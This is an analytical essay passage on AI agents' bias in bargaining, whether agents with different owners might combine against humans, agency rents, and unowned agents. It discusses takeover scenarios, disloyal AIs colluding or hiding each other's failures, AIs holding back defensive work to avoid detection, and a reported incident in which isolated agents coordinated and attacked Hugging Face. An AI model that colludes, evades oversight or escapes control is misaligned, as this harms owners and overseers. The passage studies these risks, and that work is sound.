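The answer therefore depends on whether a disposition persists when an owner has money at stake. None of these experiments tests that for human and AI labels, though two come close. Chen found that a team name still had some effect on most models when the agents could keep points, but those points belonged to the agent, and the team names were arbitrary. Cassel and colleagues gave agents tasks to finish for an operator, and the name Claude still made a large difference to who got help. But no real operator lost money, and both names belonged to AIs.

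Cassel and colleagues also found that a disposition can weaken when acting on it means giving up more. They had Claude review conversations between agents and told it that stepping in to stop abuse would leave other conversations unreviewed. When fewer than three would go unreviewed, Claude always stepped in. As the number rose, it did so less often, at least in the half of the conversations where the number made any difference. A disposition like this might affect the sale of a bicycle, where a few euros either way are easy to overlook, but not the sale of a house.

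A proper test wouldn't be hard to run. A shop would let an agent sell real bicycles and keep the proceeds. Buyers would send identically worded offers, half labelled as coming from a person and half as coming from an AI agent. If the prices differed, the researchers could tell the agent to ignore the label and see whether the difference went away.

People would not necessarily be the ones to lose. The human label removed favouritism in Wang and colleagues' experiment, and the models in Xie and colleagues' trust games were more generous to people. Of the comparisons between humans and AIs, only Soffer and colleagues' favours AIs, and it concerns what models believe rather than what they give. If delegates had the same slight disposition in favour of people, the result would be reversed, and they would split evenly with Ruth and demand 7 from Omar's agent.

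### When people see the AI label

People also distinguish between human and AI counterparts. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), groups of three players divided 12 points in each of ten rounds. Any two players could agree on a division and leave the third with nothing, or all three could agree. The points lost value with every second of delay. Each player's screen showed whether each opponent was human or AI.

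All 2,234 participants were people, and none knew which label the others saw. The players labelled AI were therefore no better or worse at bargaining than the rest, and any difference came from how others responded to the label.

In groups with both labels, players who appeared to be AIs earned an average of £0.725 per round, about 18 percent less than the £0.879 earned by players who appeared to be human. The AI-labelled players joined slightly fewer final agreements, but most of the gap came from getting less in the agreements they did join. They got less even when all three players had accepted the deal.

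The difference was present from the first offer. Human-labelled players who faced one opponent of each kind offered the human 3.33 points on average and the AI 2.39. AI-labelled players, who did not know that the others saw them as AIs, offered the human 3.23 and the AI 2.58. The gap in earnings was larger when two of the three players were labelled human than when two were labelled AI, and it did not clearly narrow over the ten rounds.

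None of these people received a share of other human-labelled players' earnings, so this too looks more like a disposition than a class interest. It may also be a bargaining tactic, because Godazgar and colleagues can't tell whether participants cared less about AIs or expected them to settle for less. That kind of expectation divided Axtell and colleagues' players into classes.

AI agents can sometimes overcome this reluctance. In *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024), 1,152 people could talk with their partner before playing games in which everyone does best if all cooperate but each player is tempted not to. Selfish agents and purely cooperative agents both got less cooperation than human partners did. Only agents built to be fair got about as much cooperation as people, and these agents occasionally went back on what they had said before the game, much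 as people did.

People may still not credit AI agents for behaving well when labels are hidden. Jiang (2025) describes three experiments in which 975 people played a game where they chose partners, some of whom were bots. The bots treated others better than the humans did. But when people couldn't see which partners were bots, they didn't choose bots more often, and they attributed the bots' good behaviour to humans and the humans' worse behaviour to bots.

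### Does the person behind an agent count?

A low offer to Omar's agent leaves Omar with less money. If people saw it that way, we would expect them to treat an AI that represents someone about as well as they treat a person, and to bargain harder only with AIs that represent nobody.

Many experiments can't answer this question because they are vague about what happens to the machine's earnings. *Social Preferences Towards Humans And Machines* (2022) reviews the instructions of earlier studies in a field of more than 160, and finds that they differ drastically in where a machine's earnings go and in what participants are told about it. These differences matter because a participant who bargains hard with a machine isn't being unfair to anyone if nobody receives its earnings.

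Godazgar and colleagues directly compared independent AI agents with AI agents acting for people. They told some groups that their opponents might include AI agents, and other groups that some players might have delegated their decisions to an AI agent. They expected a smaller penalty for delegates, but the penalties were similar, at £0.148 per round for delegates and £0.160 for independent AIs. A modest difference is still possible, because a test narrowly failed to show that the two penalties were practically equal. Some participants may also have paid little attention to the description. At the end, participants were asked only which opponents had been human and which AI, so the check wouldn't have identified someone who had forgotten that there was a person behind the AI.

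*Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) describes an experiment at the University of Osaka in which people divided 100 points with another person, with an agent based on OpenAI's GPT, or with the same kind of agent when its earnings could affect another participant's pay. One player made an offer, the other could accept it or make a counteroffer, and the first could then make a final offer. Each round of delay cut the first player's payoff by 40 percent and the second player's by 60 percent.

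These rules strongly favour whoever goes first. If both players cared only about money, the first player could claim all 100 points at the last stage, when they would be worth 36 to that player. At the middle stage, the second player would therefore have to offer the first player 60 points, also worth 36 by then, and would keep 40, worth 16 to the second player. Knowing this, the first player could open by offering 16 and keeping 84. People's choices in earlier experiments with this kind of game did not closely match this calculation, partly because they cared about fairness.

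Fu and colleagues found that people offered more to other people than to an AI agent. Linking the agent's earnings to another participant did not significantly raise offers to the agent, but it made people more willing to accept unfair offers from it, and they reached agreement sooner.

Fu and colleagues think that the first player's strong position left little room for generous offers, whereas the choice to accept or refuse made the effect on the other person more obvious. Self-interest is another possible reason. A higher offer costs the first player money, while accepting an unfair offer usually earns more than refusing it, so participants may have considered the person behind the agent mainly when doing so cost them little.

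*The Agentic Web* proposes that agents disclose whom they represent. If the laboratory finding holds elsewhere, owners have a reason to welcome this proposal, since disclosure could lead someone like Ruth to accept a worse price to avoid hurting the shop owner.

A third experiment used the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In *Exploiting the machine* (Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2025), people played either with other people or with an artificial agent that acted on behalf of a person. In games of a single round, people were as likely to cooperate with the agent as with a human. In repeated games they cooperated less with the agent. Players also reported what they expected their counterpart to do, and they were more likely to defect against an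 agent they expected to cooperate than against a human they expected to cooperate, even though the agent represented a person.

The three experiments suggest that people only partly treat harm to a delegate as harm to its principal. Participants were reluctant to reject a delegate's unfair offer when someone else's pay might depend on it. But they didn't offer delegates noticeably more than they offered an AI that worked for nobody, and they exploited delegates they expected to cooperate.

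This supports the reduction as far as money is concerned, because when someone drives a hard bargain with Omar's agent, that person gains and Omar loses. But Omar loses the money because of the AI label, and he could avoid the loss by typing the same offers himself. An agent that saves him €20 at the bicycle shop could cost him more than that when he buys from people. He also needs a different remedy from Celine, whose agent was the weaker bargainer, because a more capable agent would carry the same label.

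### How agents might respond to unfair treatment by people

Agents that keep records of their bargains will learn from this treatment. What they learn depends on how they use the records.

An agent that seeks only the best expected price will adapt to tough counterparts by conceding. In the demand game, a delegate does better by asking for 3 than for 5 once more than two in five people demand 7 from it. The resulting convention would favour people who bargain for themselves over people who send agents. If tired people conceded first, we would expect the opposite imbalance, and either could arise first in a real market.

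After Chen's scripted history of teams favouring their own members, GPT-6 Astra gave its own team's member 5.6 points more than the other team's, while Claude Opus 5.5 gave its own only 0.8 points more. When the history instead showed its own team favouring the other side, Opus gave the other team's member 3.2 points more than its own. Opus seems to copy generosity towards outsiders much more readily than favouritism towards its own side, so a developer may be able to train models that don't respond to a group's bias with bias of their own.

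The same record of people offering less to AIs could therefore lead the first kind of agent to sell Ruth the bicycle cheaply and the second kind to charge her more. The higher price would be based on how other people had treated AIs, even if Ruth had never bargained with one.

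## Whether agents with different owners would combine

An agent that charges Ruth more because of how other people have treated AIs still acts alone, and its owner gets the extra money. A conflict between AIs and humans would be more plausible if agents working for different people acted together.

Agents with different owners could combine either to benefit their owners or to benefit themselves at their owners' expense. Suppose a second bicycle shop opens across the street, and the two shops' agents settle on never selling to an unassisted person for less than €470. This cartel harms Ruth and benefits both owners, so the reduction describes it well. Now suppose instead that the two agents hide each other's mistakes, or spend some of the owners' money on computing power for themselves. The owners lose too, so an agent can gain without its principal gaining. Only this second arrangement, a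 *coalition* of agents against the people they work for, threatens the reduction.

### Hanson's doubt and Kokotajlo's reply

In *Why not wait on AI risk?* (2022), the economist Robin Hanson thought it implausible that advanced AIs would all "naturally coordinate to merge into a single system" and so escape the checks of competition. He attributed the prediction that they would to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. Yudkowsky had imagined humanity alongside 20 superintelligent systems with different goals. He expected the systems to cooperate with each other and leave humanity out, partly because people couldn't reason reliably about the systems' code and so couldn't join their agreements.

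Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes forecasts of AI development, sided with Yudkowsky in *Linkpost Robin Hanson Why Not Wait On AI Risk*, a discussion of the essay on the forum LessWrong. His main example was European colonialism. The European powers fought each other constantly, yet they divided much of Africa, Asia and South America among themselves more or less peacefully. He imagined a Native American who proposed to register as a nation, sign treaties and rely on the balance of power that kept the peace among Europeans, and said this person would have been "disastrously wrong". Kokotajlo expected something similar from rival AIs, which might compete furiously and still cut humans out of any deal they reached.

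Hanson replied that he could believe AIs would become powerful, but not that they would naturally form a coalition against people. Kokotajlo had also compared humanity's position to that of horses. Hanson thought this comparison overlooked that horses didn't build humans, and that humans didn't start out in a horse society, each serving a particular horse. AI agents do start out serving particular humans.

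Kokotajlo doubted that this mattered much, and made up a story to explain why. In 1500, European explorers find Atlantis, an island empire with the technology of ancient Greece. High cliffs surround it, so no army can land without permission. Religious law allows the Atlanteans to use European technology but forbids them to understand it or to learn a foreign language. They buy European slaves and hire European servants, craftsmen and entrepreneurs. By 1800, Europeans outnumber them 100 to 1, run almost the whole economy, and are much better with the new weapons.

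All these Europeans came on terms the Atlanteans chose, and many came as servants. Kokotajlo finds it very implausible that the Atlanteans would still be in charge. The ban on understanding technology represents the fact that people cannot keep up with AI, however hard they try. In real colonial history, the weaker side could at least hope to learn the stronger side's methods.

### How well the analogies fit

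Farmers bought tractors one at a time, each for their own reasons, and working horses disappeared without any agreement to get rid of them. Kokotajlo's example of humans having "ganged up on horses" is therefore poor evidence that AIs would form an alliance against humans. But it should still worry anyone who finds Hanson's doubt reassuring, because it shows that a group can lose almost everything without an alliance against it.

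The colonial example is better, because the European powers did sometimes act together. Armies from eight countries put down the Boxer Rebellion in China in 1900, although several of those countries were at war with each other by 1914. But the people they colonised were not their principals. A British officer in China served Britain, which received most of what he won. The example shows how agents with different owners might combine against outsiders such as Ruth, which is consistent with the reduction. In a coalition against owners, British, French and German officers would have joined forces against their own governments.

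Atlantis avoids this problem, because the Europeans there displace the people they work for. But the story gives the Europeans a class interest before they arrive, and a defender of the reduction denies that AI agents have one. A slave wants to be free whatever his master orders, and the Europeans share memories of home and an interest in better treatment. AI agents get their goals from training, and whether training gives them any interests of their own is part of the dispute.

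Kokotajlo mostly accepts this. He agrees that building the AIs gives humans a huge advantage, but thinks they would waste it by building very capable agents without solving *alignment*, which means getting an AI to pursue what people intend. Atlantis is a story about what happens if alignment fails. It is a good answer to anyone who thinks the masters would be safe even then, because the agents were introduced gradually and as servants.

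Real servants have turned on their masters too. *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (Carlier and Davidson, 2020) notes that guards have assassinated national leaders, and suggests such cases are closer to many AI risk scenarios than the usual economic models are. In Egypt in 1250, a regiment of slave soldiers killed the son and successor of the sultan who had bought them, and another of the old sultan's slave soldiers soon took the throne. But these soldiers had the same owner and had trained together. Hanson's doubt is about servants of different masters, who may never meet and whose masters may be rivals.

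### What a coalition would require

Kokotajlo's argument depends on AIs being much better at coordinating than people, and he gives four reasons to expect this. First, people are far from perfect at coordinating, so AIs should eventually surpass them at it, as in most other skills. Second, AIs may have methods that people lack, such as reading each other's source code. Third, human societies have become better at coordinating over time, and the trend should continue with AI. Fourth, people have already organised successful coups, so AIs that were only somewhat smarter and more rational could probably do so too.

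Reading source code is the most specific of these reasons, but it applies poorly to agents from rival companies, which keep their models secret. Even an agent that had a partner's code would need to confirm that the partner was running it, then predict the partner's behaviour from billions of numbers, which is much harder than reading an ordinary program. A name is easier to check but also easy to fake. Claude gave resources to GPT-5.5 when that model was labelled "Claude", so an impostor could have collected them.

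Coups also have to stay secret until they begin. *To get Robin worried about AI doom*, a later criticism of Hanson's views, points out that tens of millions of people often coordinate as one political community, and asks why AI agents should all counteract each other. But countries coordinate through published laws, courts and police. Agents plotting against their owners couldn't use these openly, and each would have to worry that another might report it.

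The risk that agents with different owners would combine depends on how independently they decide. Suppose a plan needs 100 agents to stay silent, and each has a 5 percent chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them stay silent is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 percent. If they are copies that always decide alike, the chance is 95 percent. For real copies it would be somewhere in between, because they receive different instructions and see different things.

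The number of owners doesn't tell us how many independent decision-makers there are, which is a weakness in Hanson's argument. A thousand shops with different owners can all rent their agents from the same provider. Kokotajlo thinks there may never be rival groups of AIs, because they may all be copies of one model or have had similar training.

But agents with the same design can have opposing aims. Two copies of a chess program each try to beat the other. If the agents in both bicycle shops want the best result for their own owner, it doesn't matter that they are identical. They share an aim only if training has given them a goal that doesn't depend on whom they work for, such as getting more computing power for their model. Kokotajlo also thinks developers might be able to prevent coalitions by training AIs to be bad at coordinating and rewarding them for betraying each other, but he doesn't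 expect developers to do this by default.

### Whom a disloyal agent would side with

An agent willing to betray its owner still has to choose an accomplice. The shop's agent could make a secret deal with either Ruth or Omar's agent.

Carlier's co-author, Tom Davidson, later raised this point about far more powerful systems. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, defended a scenario he had co-written, in which AIs that people failed to make loyal end up controlling the world. In the discussion that followed, Davidson asked why disloyal AIs would collude with each other rather than with some human group. One defector could expose all the rest, and people could openly offer it a reward.

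Lukas Finnveden favours offering AIs such deals, but he doubted that they would reliably prevent a takeover by AIs that are far smarter than people, widely deployed and seeking a lot of resources. He thought these AIs would probably find a way to communicate with each other, and that people would probably not make a credible offer of a large share of all future resources. He also thought that beyond some level of AI ability, people could no longer judge which AIs were telling the truth about the others.

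Another participant suggested that an AI might prefer a deal with humanity for 80 percent of everything to a three-way split with other AIs. Thane Ruthenis replied that people could neither verify nor enforce such a deal, and that the AI would betray them once it no longer needed them. The AI, in turn, would risk people not giving it the agreed share.

Suppose three disloyal AIs plan to take over and divide everything equally. Each gives the plan a 60 percent chance of working out, including the risk that the others cheat it afterward, and expects to get nothing if it fails. People offer one of them a share of everything to expose the other two. The smallest share worth accepting depends on how likely people are to keep the promise, and on how much the AI values having more:

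| Chance that people pay | Share needed if twice as much is twice as good | Share needed if four times as much is only twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 20% | 12% |
| 1 in 2 | 40% | 48% |
| 1 in 4 | 80% | No share is enough |

In the last column, the AI has diminishing returns, so each additional unit is worth less to it than the one before. People can win over such an AI with a small offer if it trusts them, but if it doesn't, a more generous offer helps very little.

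Davidson and Finnveden disagree largely about whose promises an AI would trust. Davidson thinks people have an advantage because they can use legal institutions that they are committed to upholding. AIs that plan to break the law and deceive people can't use those institutions, which makes their promises to each other less credible. He compares them to revolutionaries who turn on one another after they win.

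Finnveden expects AIs to avoid this by arranging for each to keep some bargaining power after a takeover, so they don't have to rely on promises. He also doubts that a few people could make a lasting commitment on everyone's behalf. They might give an AI "a big bitcoin wallet", but they would find it hard to give AIs legal rights that were likely to last. Even if credible offers of a large share would prevent a takeover, he puts the chance that people would make them below 50 percent. Davidson eventually agreed that superintelligent AIs would become competent enough to pursue useful deals, but that humans might not.

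If an AI did side with people, the conflict would have humans and AIs on both sides, so it would not be a conflict between the two classes. Kokotajlo expects something like this in an early phase, when each group of AIs has human supporters whom it has won over with lies. He doesn't expect it to last, because human allies become a burden as AIs gain power, and an AI at war might fight better if it didn't have to worry about harming people.

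That prediction depends heavily on the shift in power. Suppose two AIs and humanity are equally strong, and any two of them can defeat the third. If the AIs agree to split everything evenly, people can offer one of them 60 percent. The other AI can then offer people 50 percent, which is more than the 40 percent they would have kept. Whoever is left out can always offer one of the allies more, so there is no reason to expect one alliance over another. But if people contribute almost nothing to a victory, they have little to offer except the promise of a reward.

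People might also detect a coalition before it acted. In the 2025 discussion, Davidson suggested asking human experts and an AI separately for the 50 best ways to develop defensive technology. If the experts had an excellent idea that the AI had missed, that would be some evidence that the AI was holding back. Kokotajlo replied that the AI could work on many impressive projects and leave out those that would stop a takeover. He thought some employees would become suspicious but couldn't convince enough colleagues. Finnveden thought pressure would have a substantial effect if the whole company supported it, and Kokotajlo agreed that the situation would then be different.

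### How an agent can profit from its owner

These scenarios begin with agents that, unlike a faithful delegate, want something for themselves and have the means to get it. But economists have long studied how someone who works for another person can end up with more than is needed to make the work worthwhile, and the same reasoning might apply to AI agents.

Suppose the bicycle shop's owner hires a human broker to sell a shipment of bicycles for a profit of €200. A careful search for buyers costs the broker €10 in time and effort and leads to a sale 90 percent of the time. A careless search costs her nothing and leads to a sale 40 percent of the time. The owner can't watch her work, so he pays her a bonus if the bicycles sell and nothing otherwise.

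1. Careful work raises the broker's chance of getting the bonus by 50 percentage points. To make this worth €10 of effort, the bonus must be at least €20.
2. A careful broker gets the €20 bonus 90 percent of the time, so she earns €18 on average.
3. Her effort cost €10, so she comes out €8 ahead. This is her *agency rent*, what an agent gains from a task because its principal cannot fully monitor it.
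4. The owner is happy to pay it. He keeps €162 on average, compared with €80 from a careless search with no bonus.

If the owner could see how carefully the broker searched, he could pay her €10 for careful work and she would earn no rent. If sales were a weaker sign of her effort, her rent would be higher. For example, if a careless search succeeded 65 percent of the time, the bonus would have to be €40 and the rent would be €26.

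Competition between brokers can lower the rent, but not simply by lowering the bonus, because a broker who stood to earn only €15 would search carelessly. Brokers with savings could pay up to €8 in advance to get the job. The owner could also choose a broker who finds the work easier. If a careful search cost that broker only €5, a bonus of €10 would be enough, and her rent would be €4.

Carlier and Davidson think competition may be stronger among AI agents, because copying an AI is easier than teaching another person the same skills. But rents could rise as AI agents take on more complex work that is harder to monitor. They found no economic research on how much AI agents might gain from such rents.

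An AI agent probably wouldn't receive a wage, so Carlier and Davidson suggest counting computing power instead. If an agent receives ten hours of computing time for a job that needs eight, and uses the other two for its own purposes, those two hours are its rent. An agent would find it hard to save anything if its operator switched it off after each task.

An agent can also fail its principal without gaining anything. A comment under Hanson's *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* describes a 2023 experiment by Phelps and Ranson in which agents based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode their principal's objectives in a simple online shopping task. These models are now very old, and overriding an instruction doesn't by itself benefit the agent. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) uses the broader term *agency loss* for the gap between what a principal intended and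 what a system does. It applies the term to people who delegate to language models and to language models that delegate to each other. The buyer's agent that gave AI-written offers two extra units caused an agency loss but earned no rent.

### From ordinary rents to a class interest

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described how society might lose control to AI without a sudden takeover by a single system. AIs would get better at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, such as profit or fewer complaints, at the expense of what people really want. Some would also come to seek influence for its own sake.

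Hanson took this to be a prediction that AIs would earn such enormous agency rents, and fail their principals so badly, that people would be worse off than before. He thinks it more plausible that rents grow roughly in proportion to what agents produce. Doubling everything about the shipment of bicycles would double the broker's rent from €8 to €16, but it would also double the owner's average profit from €162 to €324. Hanson adds that economic models usually assume perfectly rational agents, who typically earn only modest rents. He suspects that a 12-year-old king or queen who needs people to help manage a kingdom would do better with more capable helpers.

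Christiano told Carlier and Davidson that he hadn't meant that rents would be unusually high. Ordinary rents would be enough to "make AI systems collectively better off". Humans used to be the only superpower, so he thinks they are worse off as a class once they have a rich competitor that might one day come into conflict with them. Without a conflict, he thinks AI would probably still make people richer in absolute terms, but they would have a smaller share of the influence over the future. He compares this to the effect of China's rise on Americans.

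This could happen in a hypothetical economy where people own 1,000 units of wealth and AI agents manage it for a return of 10 percent a year. The agents keep a tenth of that return as rent. People spend most of the rest, so their wealth grows by 2 percent a year. The agents save everything and earn 10 percent a year on their savings. After 30 years, people have about 1,810 units and the agents have about 1,950. People are much richer than before, but they own less than half of the total.

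Smaller rents would only delay this. The agents overtake people after about 29 years if they keep a tenth of the return, and after about 58 years if they keep a hundredth and people's wealth still grows by 2 percent a year. The size of the rent therefore matters less than whether agents can save, invest and keep what they earn. Christiano and Hanson agree that owners could take most of the wealth that AIs produce. In this example, the agents would never overtake people if owners took their agents' savings each year.

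Agents with savings would have a class interest, because a law that gave all their savings to their owners would hurt every one of them and no human. Steps 2 and 4 of the defender's argument would then be false. But sharing an interest doesn't guarantee that the agents would act together. Commuters all want better trains, for example, but most never organise to get them.

Carlier and Davidson conclude that the economic research on agents neither contradicts Christiano's scenario nor gives much support for it. One reason is that economists measure the agency rent an agent gains from a task, while Christiano worries mainly about what AIs later do with their gains. An employee who saves her wages, buys a gun and shoots her employer receives no more agency rent than if she had spent the money on a holiday.

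The models also rarely include a principal who is less intelligent than the agent. Carlier and Davidson searched extensively, asked several specialists, and found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. This weakens Hanson's point about perfectly rational agents, because the principals in such models are usually perfectly rational too. His child monarch is closer to the case that worries people, but he offers no model of it.

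Most of the models also assume that the principal knows everything the agent could do. The economist Daniel Garrett gave Carlier and Davidson an example of how easily this can go wrong. Someone rewards an agent for reducing carbon dioxide, believing it can do so only by capturing and storing the gas. If a chemical reaction would also reduce carbon dioxide but indirectly kill everyone, the reward gives the agent an incentive to use it. Garrett thinks economists pay little attention to such cases because the conclusion is so obvious. The main uncertainty is whether people would overlook an action like this, and models that assume they wouldn't can't resolve it.

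Economists also usually assume that courts enforce contracts. Carlier and Davidson think this assumption is reasonable for AIs about as intelligent as people, partly because people would stop using AIs that broke their agreements without being punished. But people would have to notice in time, and a successful coalition would try to keep them from noticing.

One reply under Hanson's post called objections of this sort "generic excuses", since no body of research can cover every combination of assumptions. This is a fair warning against rejecting the economics altogether. But Hanson's own list of things that make agents harder to manage includes easy coordination between them. For example, an owner can have a second agent check the first one's work, but this is useless if the two agree to cover for each other. The economics of rents therefore can't settle whether agents would combine, because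 the size of the rents depends partly on whether they do.

### Agents that acted together

An incident in July 2026 provides some direct evidence. During a test of OpenAI agents' hacking skills, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scorer worked.

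The incident supports Kokotajlo's view that AI agents can coordinate in large numbers without anyone telling them to, even when their developer has tried to keep them apart. It doesn't test Hanson's doubt that agents with different owners would combine. All of these agents came from OpenAI, so none had to abandon one principal to help an agent that served another. They were more like the sultan's regiment than the servants on Atlantis. About 500 agents did not join the attack, so even agents from one developer didn't all act alike.

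The attack on Hugging Face looks like the result of a misspecified objective that many agents shared. It wasn't a contest between human principals, and wanting to understand a scorer isn't hostility to humans as a class. The agents apparently weren't trying to give OpenAI or anyone else an advantage over Hugging Face. Such a case is hard to reduce to conflict between the people AI agents serve, because there may be no human gain to match the human loss.

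In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment with a very different outcome, in which agents with incompatible tasks fought each other. This is closer to the situation Hanson has in mind, since agents that serve rival owners will often have incompatible tasks. But Kokotajlo's colonial powers also fought each other and yet cooperated against outsiders, so agents that fight over one task might still combine over another.

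A better test would use agents from different developers, working for different owners. Each agent would discover that the other had failed at part of its job, and could either report the failure or help hide it. In a second version, the agent's partner would be a human employee in the same position. An agent that covered for AIs more often than for people would show the kind of bias that could support a coalition of AIs. One that covered for both equally often would be disloyal to its owner without favoring AIs over humans.

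## Agents without an owner

An agent that hides another agent's mistakes is disloyal only if it has an owner. The first step of the defender's argument assumes an owner, since it claims that AI agents that bargain do so for principals. An *unowned agent*, one that no person or organisation controls or profits from, would be a counterexample. If such an agent overcharged Ruth by €20, no other human would gain that money.

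Here, someone "profits from" an agent if they have a claim on what it gains. Selling the agent something doesn't count, because almost any agent makes money for somebody that way. The shop owner has a claim on Ruth's €470, but the company that supplies the shop's electricity doesn't.

### Four kinds of case

Suppose the shop owner dies and nobody else knows about his agent. It keeps selling bicycles from a warehouse, and the money keeps arriving in his account. Legally the money belongs to his heirs, or to the state if he has none, even if they don't know it exists. If the heirs find the account a year later, they receive the extra €20 that each customer like Ruth paid, and the reduction holds after a delay. If they never do, the gain reaches nobody. The agent may eventually run out of computing time. If the owner had prepaid €600 at €50 a month, it would stop after a year.

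An agent that controls funds can pay its own bills. The funds would probably be in cryptocurrency, because banks require a named customer, while anyone or anything with the right digital key can spend from a cryptocurrency wallet. A developer who kept a copy of the key could empty the wallet at any time and would effectively own the agent.

A copy of a model might also run outside its developer's control. If a thief runs it, the thief is its principal. A copy has no owner only if nobody directs it, and it would then have to find its own computing power.

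Finally, a legislature could give an agent legal standing, so that it or a company it runs could hold property and make contracts. The agent could still have an owner, since corporations have legal standing and shareholders own them.

| Case | Who controls it | Who receives its gains | Who answers for its acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left running | Nobody in practice, though its host can switch it off | Heirs or the state, if they find the money | The owner's estate, possibly the host or developer |
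| Pays for its own computing | Anyone who can change its code or instructions, otherwise nobody | Anyone else with the key, otherwise only the agent | Usually whoever launched it |
| Copy outside its developer's control | A thief, or nobody | A thief, or only the agent | The thief, or a developer who was careless |
| Has legal standing | The agent, within legal limits | The company's human owners, if it has any | The company, and any human whom the law makes liable |

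An agent "receives" a gain here if the money remains available for it to spend on its goals, whether or not it enjoys anything.

### What exists in late 2026

Two claims from 2026 describe something close to an unowned agent, but neither is firm evidence of one. In February the developer Sigil Wen announced that he had created the first AI that pays for its own existence, improves itself and replicates without human intervention. Cryptoast's *Un agent IA autonome qui « finance sa propre existence » avec x402 ?* reports that his system lets agents make payments through a protocol from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. This is Wen's own description, and an agent can pay its own bills while a person can still withdraw its money.

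Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected that such agents are hardly sovereign when centralised companies like OpenAI and Anthropic run the models. A company that can close an agent's account does have power over it, just as the electricity company could shut the bicycle shop. But the power to stop something is weaker than the power to direct it, and it gives the company no claim on the agent's savings.

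The other claim concerns an agent called Manfred, which formed a US company and obtained a tax number for it, according to *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026), a blog post from the blockchain company BlockEden.xyz. But the application for that number must name a "responsible party", a natural person with ultimate effective control of the company. So either a person controls Manfred's company or the application was incorrect.

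Escaped copies are harder to assess because the best public evidence is about what models can do. In April 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks in 20 groups, each covering one part of what a model would need to do to copy itself and keep the copy running. With ten attempts at each task, the best of five models, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 percent in 15 groups, or 9 when counting only the hardest versions of the tasks. The institute concluded that these models posed no credible threat of self-replication, partly because they struggled to pass identity checks and keep copies running.

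The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 said that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5 percent in 2023 to about 60 percent in 2025. It cautioned that an attempt was still unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions. Passing most of the steps separately is much easier for a model than completing all of them in sequence while someone tries to stop it. But the models tested are now old, so their scores are a poor guide to the best models of late 2026. The tests also can't show whether any model would try to replicate without instructions, or whether an unowned copy is already running.

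### Who answers for an agent, and who gains

The law can usually hold somebody responsible for what an agent does. With human agents, responsibility depends first on what the principal authorized. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, imagine someone telling an agent to send a document overnight for no more than $100. The agent may reasonably pick a $95 courier over the $75 postal service, because the instructions left that choice open. If it spends $150, it has exceeded its authority and owes the extra $50 itself.

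A software agent can't owe money, so a person or a company has to bear the cost. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. California has barred a similar defence since January 2026. According to The National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026), a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

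Being liable for harm does not mean having gained from it. The reduction therefore gets little support from the fact that most unowned agents would have a traceable deployer whom a court could hold liable. Suppose the shop owner retires, destroys his only copy of the agent's key, and leaves the agent trading. It then cheats Ruth out of €300, and a court decides that he was careless and must compensate her. He pays her €300 but never receives the €300 that the agent took, so it would be wrong to infer from the judgment that he gained.

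If a deployer still collects the agent's money, the agent's discrimination against humans does reduce to conflict between the people AI agents serve. To tell such an agent from one without an owner, an investigator would have to check who can withdraw its funds, who can change its instructions, and who holds other assets that rise in value when it does well.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) note in *How to Count AIs* that there may be nobody worth suing, because an AI agent's principal may be dead, insolvent, beyond the court's jurisdiction or impossible to find. They also think that human liability alone would be too weak even when the principal is available. They compare it to a legal system in which Wal-Mart could be sued over a murderous employee but nobody could punish the employee, who is best placed to prevent the murder. But Cheong, Hua and colleagues point out in *AI Agents Are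 Not Ready to be Agents* that software, unlike an employee, has nothing to lose.

### Laws against AI personhood

Giving agents something to lose would probably mean letting them, or companies they run, own property. *Legal personhood* is the capacity to hold legal rights and duties, such as the right to own a house or the duty to answer a lawsuit. Humans and corporations both have it.

Several US states have passed laws to prevent AI systems from gaining legal personhood. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) lists Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, and criticises such laws as premature and too categorical. Tennessee followed in April 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026). The Utah Legislature's *Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)* forbids government bodies from granting legal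 personhood to AI or recognising it. The ban also covers bodies of water, atmospheric gases and astronomical objects.

*Can AI be conscious in Ohio* counts bills of this kind in twelve states and traces the early ones mainly to opposition to the "rights of nature" movement, whose supporters want rivers and other natural objects to count as legal persons. More recent sponsors also cite religious belief, child safety, and the fear that companies will blame their software for harm. A Kentucky legislator who has requested a bill for 2027 worries that criminals will blame AI for their crimes, according to LEX 18's *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility*. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* argues that a ban adds little because courts can already hold several parties responsible for one harm.

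These laws matter less to the reduction than they seem to. A ban stops an agent from legally owning the money in its wallet, but it doesn't transfer the money to a human. If only the agent has the key, it can keep spending. A ban also might not prevent software from running a company, because the company would be the legal person.

### Companies without people

Some US company law may already allow software to run a company that has no owner. A limited liability company (LLC) normally has members, who own it. Under a uniform act that many states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members, but according to a post on Oxford Law Blogs (2019), the company's operating agreement can change this default. New York's statute allows 180 days or another period set in the agreement. A founder could therefore write an agreement that puts software in charge and then leave.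 The company would keep its property and its right to make contracts, and nobody would own it. It is unclear whether a court would accept this arrangement.

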